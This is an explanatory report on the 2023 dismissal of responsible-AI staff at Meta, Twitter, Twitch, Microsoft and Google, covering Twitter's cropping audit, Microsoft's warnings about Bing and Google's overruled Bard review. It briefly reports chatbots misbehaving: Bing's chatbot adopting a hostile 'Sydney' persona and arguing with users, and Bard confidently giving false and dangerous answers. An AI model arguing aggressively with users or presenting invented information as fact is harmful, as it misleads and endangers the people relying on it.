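# Cuts to responsible-AI teams at Microsoft, Google and other technology companies in 2023

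## What responsible-AI teams did, and the closures at Meta, Twitter and Twitch

"Responsible AI" is the technology industry's term for work meant to make AI products fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Between September 2022 and the spring of 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's streaming site Twitch all dismissed or dispersed people who did this work. The Financial Times covered these cases together on 29 March 2023 in *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, which the Italian site Creatori di Futuro reprinted. The article put the number of affected staff in the dozens, compared with tens of thousands of layoffs across the industry. The cuts drew attention because millions of people were just beginning to try generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and the companies selling it were losing staff whose job was to ask what could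 go wrong.

Most of these jobs were only a few years old. Duffy (2023), in *‘It’s an especially bad time’* for CNN, recounted that online platforms hired people to work on election safety, misinformation and extremism after the 2016 US presidential election, and that some also formed ethical AI teams. Companies published AI principles, hired social scientists and released software for checking whether a model treats groups of people equally. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, trace this growth to public distrust of the industry and note that critics quickly called much of it "ethics washing". For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 practitioners, who spent their time building reusable tools, writing documentation and trying to get ethics checks into the normal product release process. Much of this work depended on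 knowing the right people in the product teams.

### Four ways to organise the work

Companies have arranged this work in at least four ways, and a closure means something different in each.

A policy office, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, writes the rules. A separate central team of specialists advises many product teams on how to follow them. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which the company eliminated in March 2023, was a central team. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said that product staff would read the office's principles and have no idea how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them. Embedded staff work inside one product team and report to its managers. They are close to the decisions, but the manager who sets their priorities usually also has a launch date to meet. A research group studies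 AI systems for flaws and sometimes publishes the results, but relies on others to change the product.

In practice, these roles overlap. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), a catalogue of roles and skills, separates policy analysts, who interpret and implement a given policy, from researchers, who pursue a research agenda. But the duties it lists for researchers also include assessing their own company's products and helping to put policy into practice. The practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said that research groups, internal review boards, and roles within or across product groups all helped. These functions also depend on one another. A company that closes its central team but keeps its policy office still has its rules, but has fewer people to explain them to engineers.

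### The layoffs and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google and Anthropic followed with their own chatbots, Bard and Claude. The technology industry had started laying off staff before ChatGPT's release, and two of the closures described below also happened before it. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, put the industry's total job cuts since the start of 2022 at more than 300,000.

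The layoffs also hit people who built AI, so Meta was not simply replacing ethicists with AI engineers. When it laid off 11,000 employees in November 2022, it cut an entire 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability, VentureBeat reported that month. Some members worked on ranking and recommendations, others on making machine learning more efficient or on using AI to design chips. Georgios Gousios, a former member, compared the group to an "elite army tactical squad".

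### Meta

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta), set up the company's Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Some accounts put its size at about 20 people and others at two dozen, including engineers and ethicists. It was a central team that gave advice across the company and owned no product. The team looked for possible harms in new products and in changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and consulted privacy specialists, users and academics, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). For example, it advised Facebook Dating against a filter that would have let users sort potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal.

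The Journal broke the news of the team's closure in September 2022. Accounts of Meta's reasons differ. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reports that the company said it was committed to the team's goals but gave no reason for the change. In IT World Canada's version, a spokesperson added that the money would be better spent on teams dedicated to specific issues, which doesn't explain the timing. Financial pressure probably played a part. In July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told investors and staff to expect smaller teams.

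Meta said at the time that it would reassign most of the team but could not guarantee everyone a job. In March 2023 it told Bove that most were still at the company, working directly with product teams. Nobody outside Meta has published a count, but if Meta's account is right, it replaced a central team with staff embedded in product teams and lost relatively few people.

Moving specialists into product groups still has drawbacks. In 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations cut these workers off from institutional knowledge and from the colleagues they relied on. A specialist who has spent years learning whom to call in each product group loses much of that knowledge by moving into one of them. Specialists in one group, such as Facebook Dating, also have no obvious reason to notice that another, such as Instagram,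 is about to make the same mistake.

Meta also had a similarly named unit, the Responsible AI team. In 2022 the company spread this team's staff more closely among its product design groups. Some members lost their jobs early in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. On 18 November 2023 Meta confirmed to Reuters (2023) that it was dispersing the rest, most to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. It said it wanted them closer to the development of core products. A month earlier, Meta had begun offering advertisers tools that generate images and text.

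The link to generative AI is direct here, since Meta moved the staff towards the new products. The announcement did not address whether they could still raise objections there. Meta had also been moving its other AI researchers nearer to product groups. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as part of a trend among large firms whose central AI groups had struggled to turn research into products. It also gives a reason to keep a central team while a technology is new, which is that one group can more easily share lessons and set standards. Generative AI was still new in 2023, so this reasoning applied to it.

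### Twitter

Twitter's team left the clearest public record of the three companies' ethics units. It was called ML (machine learning) Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, or META, and the name is unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known specialist in applied algorithmic ethics, directed it. The team worked mostly as a research group and, unusually, regularly published flaws in Twitter's own systems.

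Its best-known project concerned how Twitter cropped photographs. From 2018 Twitter cropped pictures in the timeline with a saliency model, trained on records of human eye movements to predict where a person will look first. The model scored every region of a picture, and Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that the crop favoured Madland's white face over a Black colleague's, and users ran hundreds of informal tests over one weekend.

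Two members of the ethics team and a colleague from another research group then tested the model properly. They joined photos of people of different races and genders at random and recorded which face the model scored higher. With no bias, each would win half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from that even split:

| Comparison | Difference from parity | In favour of |
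|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| White and Black people | 4% | White people |
| White and Black women | 7% | White women |
| White and Black men | 2% | White men |

Users had also complained that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. The audit did not support this. In about 3% of images, for men and women alike, the crop landed somewhere other than the head, typically on something like the number on a sports shirt. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the researchers' academic paper, also reported systematic disparities, using formal measures of fairness between groups.

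The team's researchers argued that even a perfectly balanced model would take the choice away from the person posting the picture. Twitter concluded that cropping was a decision "best made by people" and started showing photos of standard proportions in full on phones. In at least this case, the team's work changed a product that some 200 million people used every day. The Financial Times later credited the team with fixing a bias in the algorithm, but Twitter had instead stopped cropping most of these photos.

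The team then asked outsiders to look for what it had missed. Software companies have long paid hackers who report security holes, and Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first such contest for algorithmic bias. Entrants received the cropping model and its code and had from 30 July to 6 August 2021 to document a harm, with prizes of $500 to $3,500. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the model favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it seldom picked out people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

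The contest's judges gave extra points for harms that affect more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticized this rule, pointing out that it steers entrants away from harms to small minorities such as trans people.

Chowdhury had needed permission from senior executives for all of this, and their backing would last only as long as they stayed. Parag Agrawal, then chief technology officer, approved the contest, and Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, signalled support. When the legal, security or marketing departments hesitated, the team's product lead reminded them that Agrawal supported the work.

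Elon Musk took over Twitter at the end of October 2022. On 4 November the company laid off about half its staff, some 3,500 people according to The Hill, including its ethics team. VentureBeat reported that the whole team was gone, and Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs. Bove dates the team's end to a few days before the mass layoffs, which is hard to reconcile with Chowdhury's post of 4 November, which showed a screenshot of a locked email account under the words "Happy layoff eve!"

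Twitter gave no reason for cutting this team in particular. Its members had expected the cut, and in the weeks before the takeover they rushed to publish months of research. They had found in 2021 that Twitter promoted right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones, and they left further work on political bias unfinished. At the time, Musk was proposing to publish Twitter's algorithm. WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team* noted that the dismissed researchers had worked on exposing the hidden biases of such systems, and reported no successor to continue that work.

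### Twitch

The evidence is thinnest for Twitch. On 20 March 2023, Clancy (2023), the chief executive, announced in *An update about our workforce* that the company was laying off just over 400 people. Clancy attributed the cuts to the wider economy and to lower user and revenue growth than expected. The same day, Twitch's parent, Amazon, announced about 9,000 job losses across the company, on top of 18,000 in January, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch lays off more than 400 employees*.

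Clancy did not mention AI ethics. The news that Twitch had closed its ethics team came from people who had worked there or knew of the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) described the team as new and reported that Twitch had also cut about 15% of the staff who monitored abusive or illegal behaviour on the site. Neither Bloomberg nor the Financial Times gave the ethics team's size, and there is little record of its work.

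After closing its responsible-AI team, Twitch made every team working on AI products accountable for bias, a person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times. Meta said it kept most of its specialists and moved them next to the engineers, whereas Twitch, as far as anyone reported, let its specialists go and gave the engineers the duty. Making a team accountable for bias is useful only if someone on it knows how to measure bias, and Twitter's cropping audit took people with that skill several months.

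### Were these cuts part of an AI race?

The earliest of these closures came before ChatGPT appeared, which counts against the AI race as their motive. Meta's Responsible Innovation team had been gone for more than two months by then, and Twitter's ethics team for more than three weeks. Twitter's cut came as a new owner was dismissing half the company. Press accounts in March 2023 listed these closures alongside the ones at Microsoft and Google. Jevin West, who studies information at the University of Washington, told Duffy that the companies were racing on AI and "probably don't want teams slowing them down", though he offered this as a guess.

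Twitch made its cut during the rush, but Clancy blamed the economy, and nothing on record ties the decision to a chatbot. A bad year explains the 400 layoffs, but not why they included the ethics team.

Other people Duffy interviewed suggested more mundane reasons why such teams were easy to cut. One was that American lawmakers had passed few new rules requiring the work. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, thought that chief executives had paid for safety staff for years, had still been criticised, and had begun to wonder whether the investment was worth it. Zuckerberg said in March 2023 that Meta wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", a goal that put ethicists' jobs at risk regardless of the chatbot market. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, believed that Twitter's cuts had made it easier for other companies to follow.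 That may be true of Twitch, but Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team two months before Twitter made its cuts.

Microsoft is the only company for which there is direct evidence that generative AI drove a cut. On a recorded call, an executive told its ethics team that the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high".

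## Microsoft: the closing of the Ethics and Society team

In autumn 2022, John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, told the Ethics and Society team on a call that most of its members would move to other parts of the company. About five months later, on another call, the few remaining members learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Platformer, a newsletter that obtained a recording of the first call, first reported the closure on 13 March 2023.

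### What the team did

Ethics and Society was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It applied Microsoft's AI principles to specific design decisions. A designer cannot tell from a principle such as transparency, for example, whether a chatbot should call itself "I". The team wrote rules where none existed. It also trained and advised product leaders, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023.

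One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms an AI product could cause and discussed them during development. The team published the game as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". In its last year, the team worked mainly on the risks of building OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

### From 30 people to none

A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven. Microsoft transferred most of the others to different groups. Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans easily, but they joined the daily meetings of the Bing team, which was racing to launch a chatbot. In December, Montgomery emailed them that their work remained vital and that more teams "will also need our help".

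On 6 March 2023, Microsoft summoned the members of its Ethics and Society team to an 11:30 a.m. Pacific time video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery and told them their team was closing.

The team closed in March, although the Financial Times and a newspaper article on the site Prasashan put the closure in January. The Prasashan article described it as part of that month's layoffs. January can't be right, because the team was still writing up concerns about Bing's chatbot after it launched in February. The confusion probably arose because Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January and carried them out over many months. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, counted the closure among those cuts.

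### Pressure from the top

In the recorded meeting, Montgomery said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI's newest models and their successors in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He said much of the team would move because of that pressure. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's negative effects on society were significant. Montgomery refused, saying that the pressures were the same as before. He added that "there's a lot of stuff being ground up into the sausage" and that the employee could probably be thankful not to see what he saw.

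When staff asked about the team's future, he assured them that it was "evolving" and would not disappear. He said the product teams would take on more of the work, while the central hub would give up some of its abilities and responsibilities.

The two arguments are compatible, because an ethics specialist may be more useful working beside a product's engineers when the product is about to change quickly. But in the remarks that Platformer published, Montgomery said the team would break up because leaders wanted speed, and he did not describe the transfers as a way to make fast releases safer.

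The pressure came from Microsoft's own plans. It can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until weeks later. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. There was a lot of money at stake. When Microsoft relaunched Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

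The recording is direct evidence only about the October transfers. Mackie attributes the March closure largely to the same pressure, which is plausible, but nobody has published the reason Montgomery gave on the second call. By then Microsoft was also cutting 10,000 jobs, and a team of seven that had already lost most of its members was easy to cut.

In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and that its lead may be only weeks. Schillace is not reported to have had a part in closing the team. His argument also depends on which faults a company can fix later. Microsoft could correct a chatbot's wrong answers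 in the next version, but it would struggle to restore the sales an artist had lost to imitations in the meantime.

### Microsoft's defence

Publicly, Microsoft discussed team structure but did not mention the pressure. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's growing investment had at times meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective". The spokesperson said that over six years Microsoft had added people in product teams and enlarged the Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses of AI across the company.

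Natasha Crampton, the head of that office, gave the fullest account in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (1 May 2023). She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers customers models such as GPT-4, and had moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Crampton argued that a single team or discipline in charge of ethics could never have met Microsoft's goals, and that the company had spread responsibility across its business groups, as it already did for privacy, security and accessibility.

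Microsoft had never left everything to one team, though that is a good argument against doing so. It already had the Office of Responsible AI, a research committee called Aether and, since 2020, a network of "champions" in its product groups. Crampton did not explain why this system worked better without the seven people who helped designers apply the rules.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, stressed that the cut was small. He said that fewer than 10 people had lost their jobs, that some former members now worked in other responsible-AI groups, and that hundreds of people were working on these issues "across the company". The Financial Times reported that the hundreds worked in the Office of Responsible AI, but Shaw's version is almost certainly right. According to Crampton's post, Microsoft had only 129 full-time responsible-AI workers in the whole company, so the office can't have had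 hundreds.

Former team members were more worried about the gap the team left. One told Platformer that nobody would now look at the design of AI products as a whole, and that the decision had exposed both the business and "human beings" to risk. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, recalled finding ethical principles embedded throughout Microsoft when she visited several years earlier. She told Meyer that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

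### The Bing Image Creator memo

The team's advice had met resistance before the closure. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written prompts into pictures. Testers had entered an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, and got images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and that their complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. The memo was formally about brand risk, which suggests that the team expected executives to pay more attention to Microsoft's reputation than to artists' incomes.

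OpenAI had changed its terms of service to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team also objected to this, calling it "ethically suspect" to tell someone they owned a picture if the system had mathematically replicated another person's work. It thought that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and that many did not know how quickly AI could produce variations on it.

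The memo proposed several remedies, including blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace where a search for an artist's name would bring up that artist's work for sale. Employees say Microsoft adopted neither and launched the tool in a handful of test countries in October 2022. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible-AI staff.

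Both accounts may be true. Microsoft could have made other changes while rejecting these two, but Platformer's report gives no details of any. The name filter was a more modest request than the marketplace, which would have been a new business with contracts and payments. Microsoft took a similar step for the 2024 elections, when it instructed its image tools to refuse requests for pictures of named candidates, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). By then, at least, the company considered it practical to block requests by name when it thought the risk was serious enough.

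A similar complaint about consent reached the courts in February 2023, when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images for training. Microsoft began consulting publishers and creators that year. It later gave website owners more control over how it used their content, a measure that its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) links to news publishers' worries about AI training. This answered part of the memo's objection, but a painter cannot use these controls for pictures on other people's websites.

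### Warnings about the Bing chatbot

Microsoft's ethicists and other employees had been worried about a chatbot since roughly May 2022. In several documents they warned that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Some argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a system that sometimes made things up.

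After Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, the remaining members of Ethics and Society recorded three more concerns: users might rely on it too much, its wrong answers might mislead them, and they might mistake it for a human because it said "I" and used emojis.

The concern about wrong answers proved justified almost at once, since the new chatbots repeatedly presented invented information as fact. In the most notorious failure, users found that Bing's chatbot could slip into an aggressive alternate persona called Sydney and argue with them. Microsoft blamed leading prompts and limited how many questions a user could ask in a row. None of the team's published warnings describes this behaviour, so they are not evidence that Microsoft's ethicists foresaw it or that executives ignored a warning about it.

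Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the guidelines of its Office of Responsible AI. Three people said that ethics experts on the chatbot project could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to build its systems, even though transparency is one of Microsoft's principles. Crampton replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. She also said that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results, and that six years of ethics work had allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully".

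Crampton's reply and the employees' complaint could both be true, since key people may well have seen the data while the ethics specialists did not. On the wider charge, five unnamed insiders contradict the executive responsible for the rules. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because Microsoft has published no record of which requirements Bing's chatbot met before its launch.

### Did the responsible-AI staff grow?

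Microsoft's main answer to its critics was that more people than ever were doing this work. It has published two totals that make it possible to test part of that claim:

| Published | People working on responsible AI | Full time | As part of a wider job |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 350 | 129 | About 220 |
| May 2024 | Over 400 | More than half | Less than half |

The increase came in the second half of 2023, when the total rose by 16.6%. Full-time staff grew much faster, from 129 to more than 200. This gain of at least 70 people was about ten times the number who lost their jobs when Ethics and Society closed.

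Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the people added to the team included existing employees as well as new hires. The number doing this work part-time appears to have fallen from about 220 to roughly 200 or fewer, which suggests that some people moved from part-time to full-time. Such moves would fulfill Crampton's 2023 promise that Microsoft would assign more of its people to the work full time.

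The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the total made the effort look bigger than it was. The group counted the 400 people as about 300 full-time jobs and compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. On those figures, at most about 4% of the company's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. This gives a useful sense of scale, but there is no agreed figure for how high the share should be.

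When it closed the team, Microsoft said that its responsible-AI staff had grown over the previous six years. This claim is harder to check because the company published no earlier totals. Microsoft dates its responsible-AI efforts to 2017, so the staff would almost certainly have grown by 2023. Critics wanted to know whether the number had fallen between the October reorganisation and the March closure, but there are no figures for that period. The available figures show growth in late 2023, but there are no comparable totals for later years in the sections on staff and governance in the 2025 report or in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

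According to the 2024 report, the additional people included staff who build shared tools, check whether products are ready to launch, or attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Microsoft also expanded its network of champions to more than 140 employees, who advise their own product groups on applying the company's rules. Of the work described in the later reports, theirs is the closest to what the old team did.

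### Rules and leadership in 2026

Crampton remains in charge of the work and signed the foreword to the 2026 report as Chief Responsible AI Officer. A Responsible AI Council, led by Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president, provides senior oversight. Scott is one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery cited in 2022. His role gives responsible AI a powerful sponsor, but it also means that someone who can slow a product down has a strong interest in shipping it.

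Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019. The company published a second version in 2022 and has now rebuilt it. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers AI that it deploys, including other companies' systems. In the developer chapter, core requirements apply to every model, platform and application, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when an AI agent can act by itself. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the company can update these situational rules as capabilities and risks change.

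Some of the new rules address problems that Ethics and Society raised in 2023. A Sensitive Interactions Policy requires product teams to prevent their systems from behaving as if they were human, and sets limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with them. Microsoft also publishes summaries of the data behind some of its own models, partly because of new rules in California and the European Union. The team's warnings may not have led to either measure, and the data summaries do not cover the OpenAI systems that its members had asked about.

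Launch reviews have become routine at Microsoft. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It also conducted more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", a category for AI that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. To cope with the volume, Microsoft has employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements that apply. The review totals do not measure how often a reviewer stopped or delayed a release.

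Incident counts have a similar limit. Microsoft said in its 2025 report that every AI incident in 2024 involved people trying to misuse its systems, and none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. Such a count is unlikely to include people who slowly become too dependent on a chatbot, a harm the ethics team had feared.

In September 2026 the company's Microsoft AI division published a separate draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for public consultation. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft concentrates on keeping humans in control of superintelligent AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, called it a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code is for models that Microsoft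 builds itself. Bing's chatbot and Image Creator ran on OpenAI's models in 2023, and some Microsoft applications still use other companies' models. Safeguards for those products still depend on the Responsible AI Standard and the people who apply it.

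## Google: layoffs, the Bard review and later reorganisations

Google's responsible-AI group lost at least three people in January 2023, including its head of governance and programs, when Google and its parent company, Alphabet, laid off about 12,000. Google appears in lists of that year's cuts because of these losses, although it closed no ethics team. Bloomberg reported the losses in April, in an article that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). That article and one in the New York Times the same month also described a more serious dispute among remaining employees. Two reviewers had recommended against releasing Google's chatbot, Bard, and their director had changed their document before the launch.

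The layoffs and the Bard dispute involved different groups, though press accounts use "AI ethics" for both. The layoffs were in Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, a research organisation run by Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. The Bard reviewers worked for Jen Gennai, who had founded the Responsible Innovation team to check Google's projects against its AI Principles.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the promise to double the team

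Croak's group came out of a crisis in Google's ethical AI team, whose co-leads, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 and February 2021 respectively. Google had blocked them from publishing a paper warning that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could produce abusive or discriminatory text.

According to the New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted, Google pushed both researchers out. Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal Google Drive account. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. In 2022, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* reported that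 Google had fired both women after a disagreement over the paper, and that Google disputed this.

In February 2021 Google put five or six teams under Croak. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise them. That May, Croak promised to double the ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding, but gave no deadline. A year later Google would not say how many people it had added. Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist who had left to join Gebru's new institute, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said the teams were still growing.

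If the pledge was to double the staff to 200, the group had about 100 people in 2021. Three layoffs would then be roughly 3% of the staff, or less if the group had grown. The cut was small compared with Microsoft's, but losing the person in charge of governance probably did more damage than a cut of that size normally would.

The group had limited influence on products even at full strength. It belonged to Google's research division, separate from Search, Ads and YouTube. Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, said in 2022 that those businesses did not need its approval for anything. Its members had to persuade them that ethical advice would make a product better. Lemoine thought YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions that did ask for reviews, because they heard from customers when something went wrong. Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, said the merger had given the work more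 visibility and made it easier to build shared tools, such as software that helps write "model cards", short documents describing an AI model.

An anonymous former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this had affected the employee's performance review. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a company can weaken ethics work without dismissing anyone.

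### The "code red"

Before ChatGPT, Google was reluctant to release chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but then judged it too risky to launch, three people told the New York Times. A former employee said Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models and would sometimes test ideas on other companies' models first.

By December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and become more willing to take risks. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

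Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and president of global affairs, met with the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful committee that included research and safety executives. He told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. Gennai attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, she recalled Walker saying, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

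In the recording, Gennai recalls what Walker said, but Walker himself is not heard. It is still good evidence of what Gennai, as their director, told her reviewers about the company's wishes some time before they had to assess Bard. She also told them that some of the executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai called a meeting of her team in December to discuss how to speed up releases. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but Gennai suggested that a lower score could be enough for a launch in fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. "On 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said.

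Bloomberg's article does not explain how Google calculated the score, so an 80 does not necessarily mean that one answer in five was biased. Gennai's remark is important because she was in charge of applying the AI Principles and was telling reviewers, before they had seen the finished product, that they might have to accept weaker compliance with one of them. She was not announcing a new rule for Bard.

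### The Bard review

Gennai's team had already written down its concerns that chatbots could give false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online.

Google also asked employees outside the team to try Bard before its launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving answers could get someone seriously injured or killed. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. By then Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing, and Google was announcing new AI features.

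In March two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation. They recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Gennai then changed the document. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled the evaluation. On 21 March Google opened Bard to some users and called it an experiment.

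In response, Gennai told the New York Times that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She also said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". The leaders required further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

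Much of Gennai's response fits what the unnamed sources said. She did not deny removing the recommendation, and gave a reason for doing so. She could also have added risks to the list while describing some of them as less severe. Only the two versions of the document would show whether she understated the danger, and neither is public.

Her point about who decided is fair, since a director of reviewers should not be blamed alone for a launch that senior executives approved. But if those executives were making the decision, it was very important for them to know that two reviewers had advised against it. Neither newspaper account establishes whether anyone told them.

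The word "experiment" is a weak point in Gennai's defence. Employees said leaders had chosen it partly to make the public more forgiving, and Gennai said it also meant that reviewers could not recommend against a launch. If both are right, Google could narrow its reviewers' role by changing what it called the product. A limited release deserves a lighter check than a worldwide one because it can harm fewer people and the company can learn from mistakes. That would justify a different recommendation, such as a smaller launch, but it is hard to see why it should rule out a recommendation altogether.

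Google said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. If so, the reviewers may have limited the release even though they failed to stop it. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" coming from the code red. Others who worked on ethics said that they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them, and that speaking up had become futile.

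### Which reviews were compulsory

An employee at Google could launch many AI features without any ethics review. Two employees described the rules to Bloomberg in April 2023:

| Type of work | Ethics review |
|---|---|
| Research papers | Compulsory |
| AI research in delicate areas, such as biometrics, identity features or children | Compulsory "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team |
| Google Cloud's customer deals and products for release | Compulsory, through Google Cloud's own process |
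| Most other products and features | Voluntary |

Google therefore controlled what its researchers published more tightly than most of what its product teams launched. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing mathematically that the largest AI models are more vulnerable to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, but El Mhamdi refused and published the paper through the École Polytechnique in France instead. He resigned in early 2023, complaining of "research censorship". Hanna had called the same review process "arbitrary" because the outcome depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got.

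Google reviewed Bard, so making reviews compulsory would not have changed the outcome. The reviewers could neither block a launch nor ensure that their advice reached the people who could.

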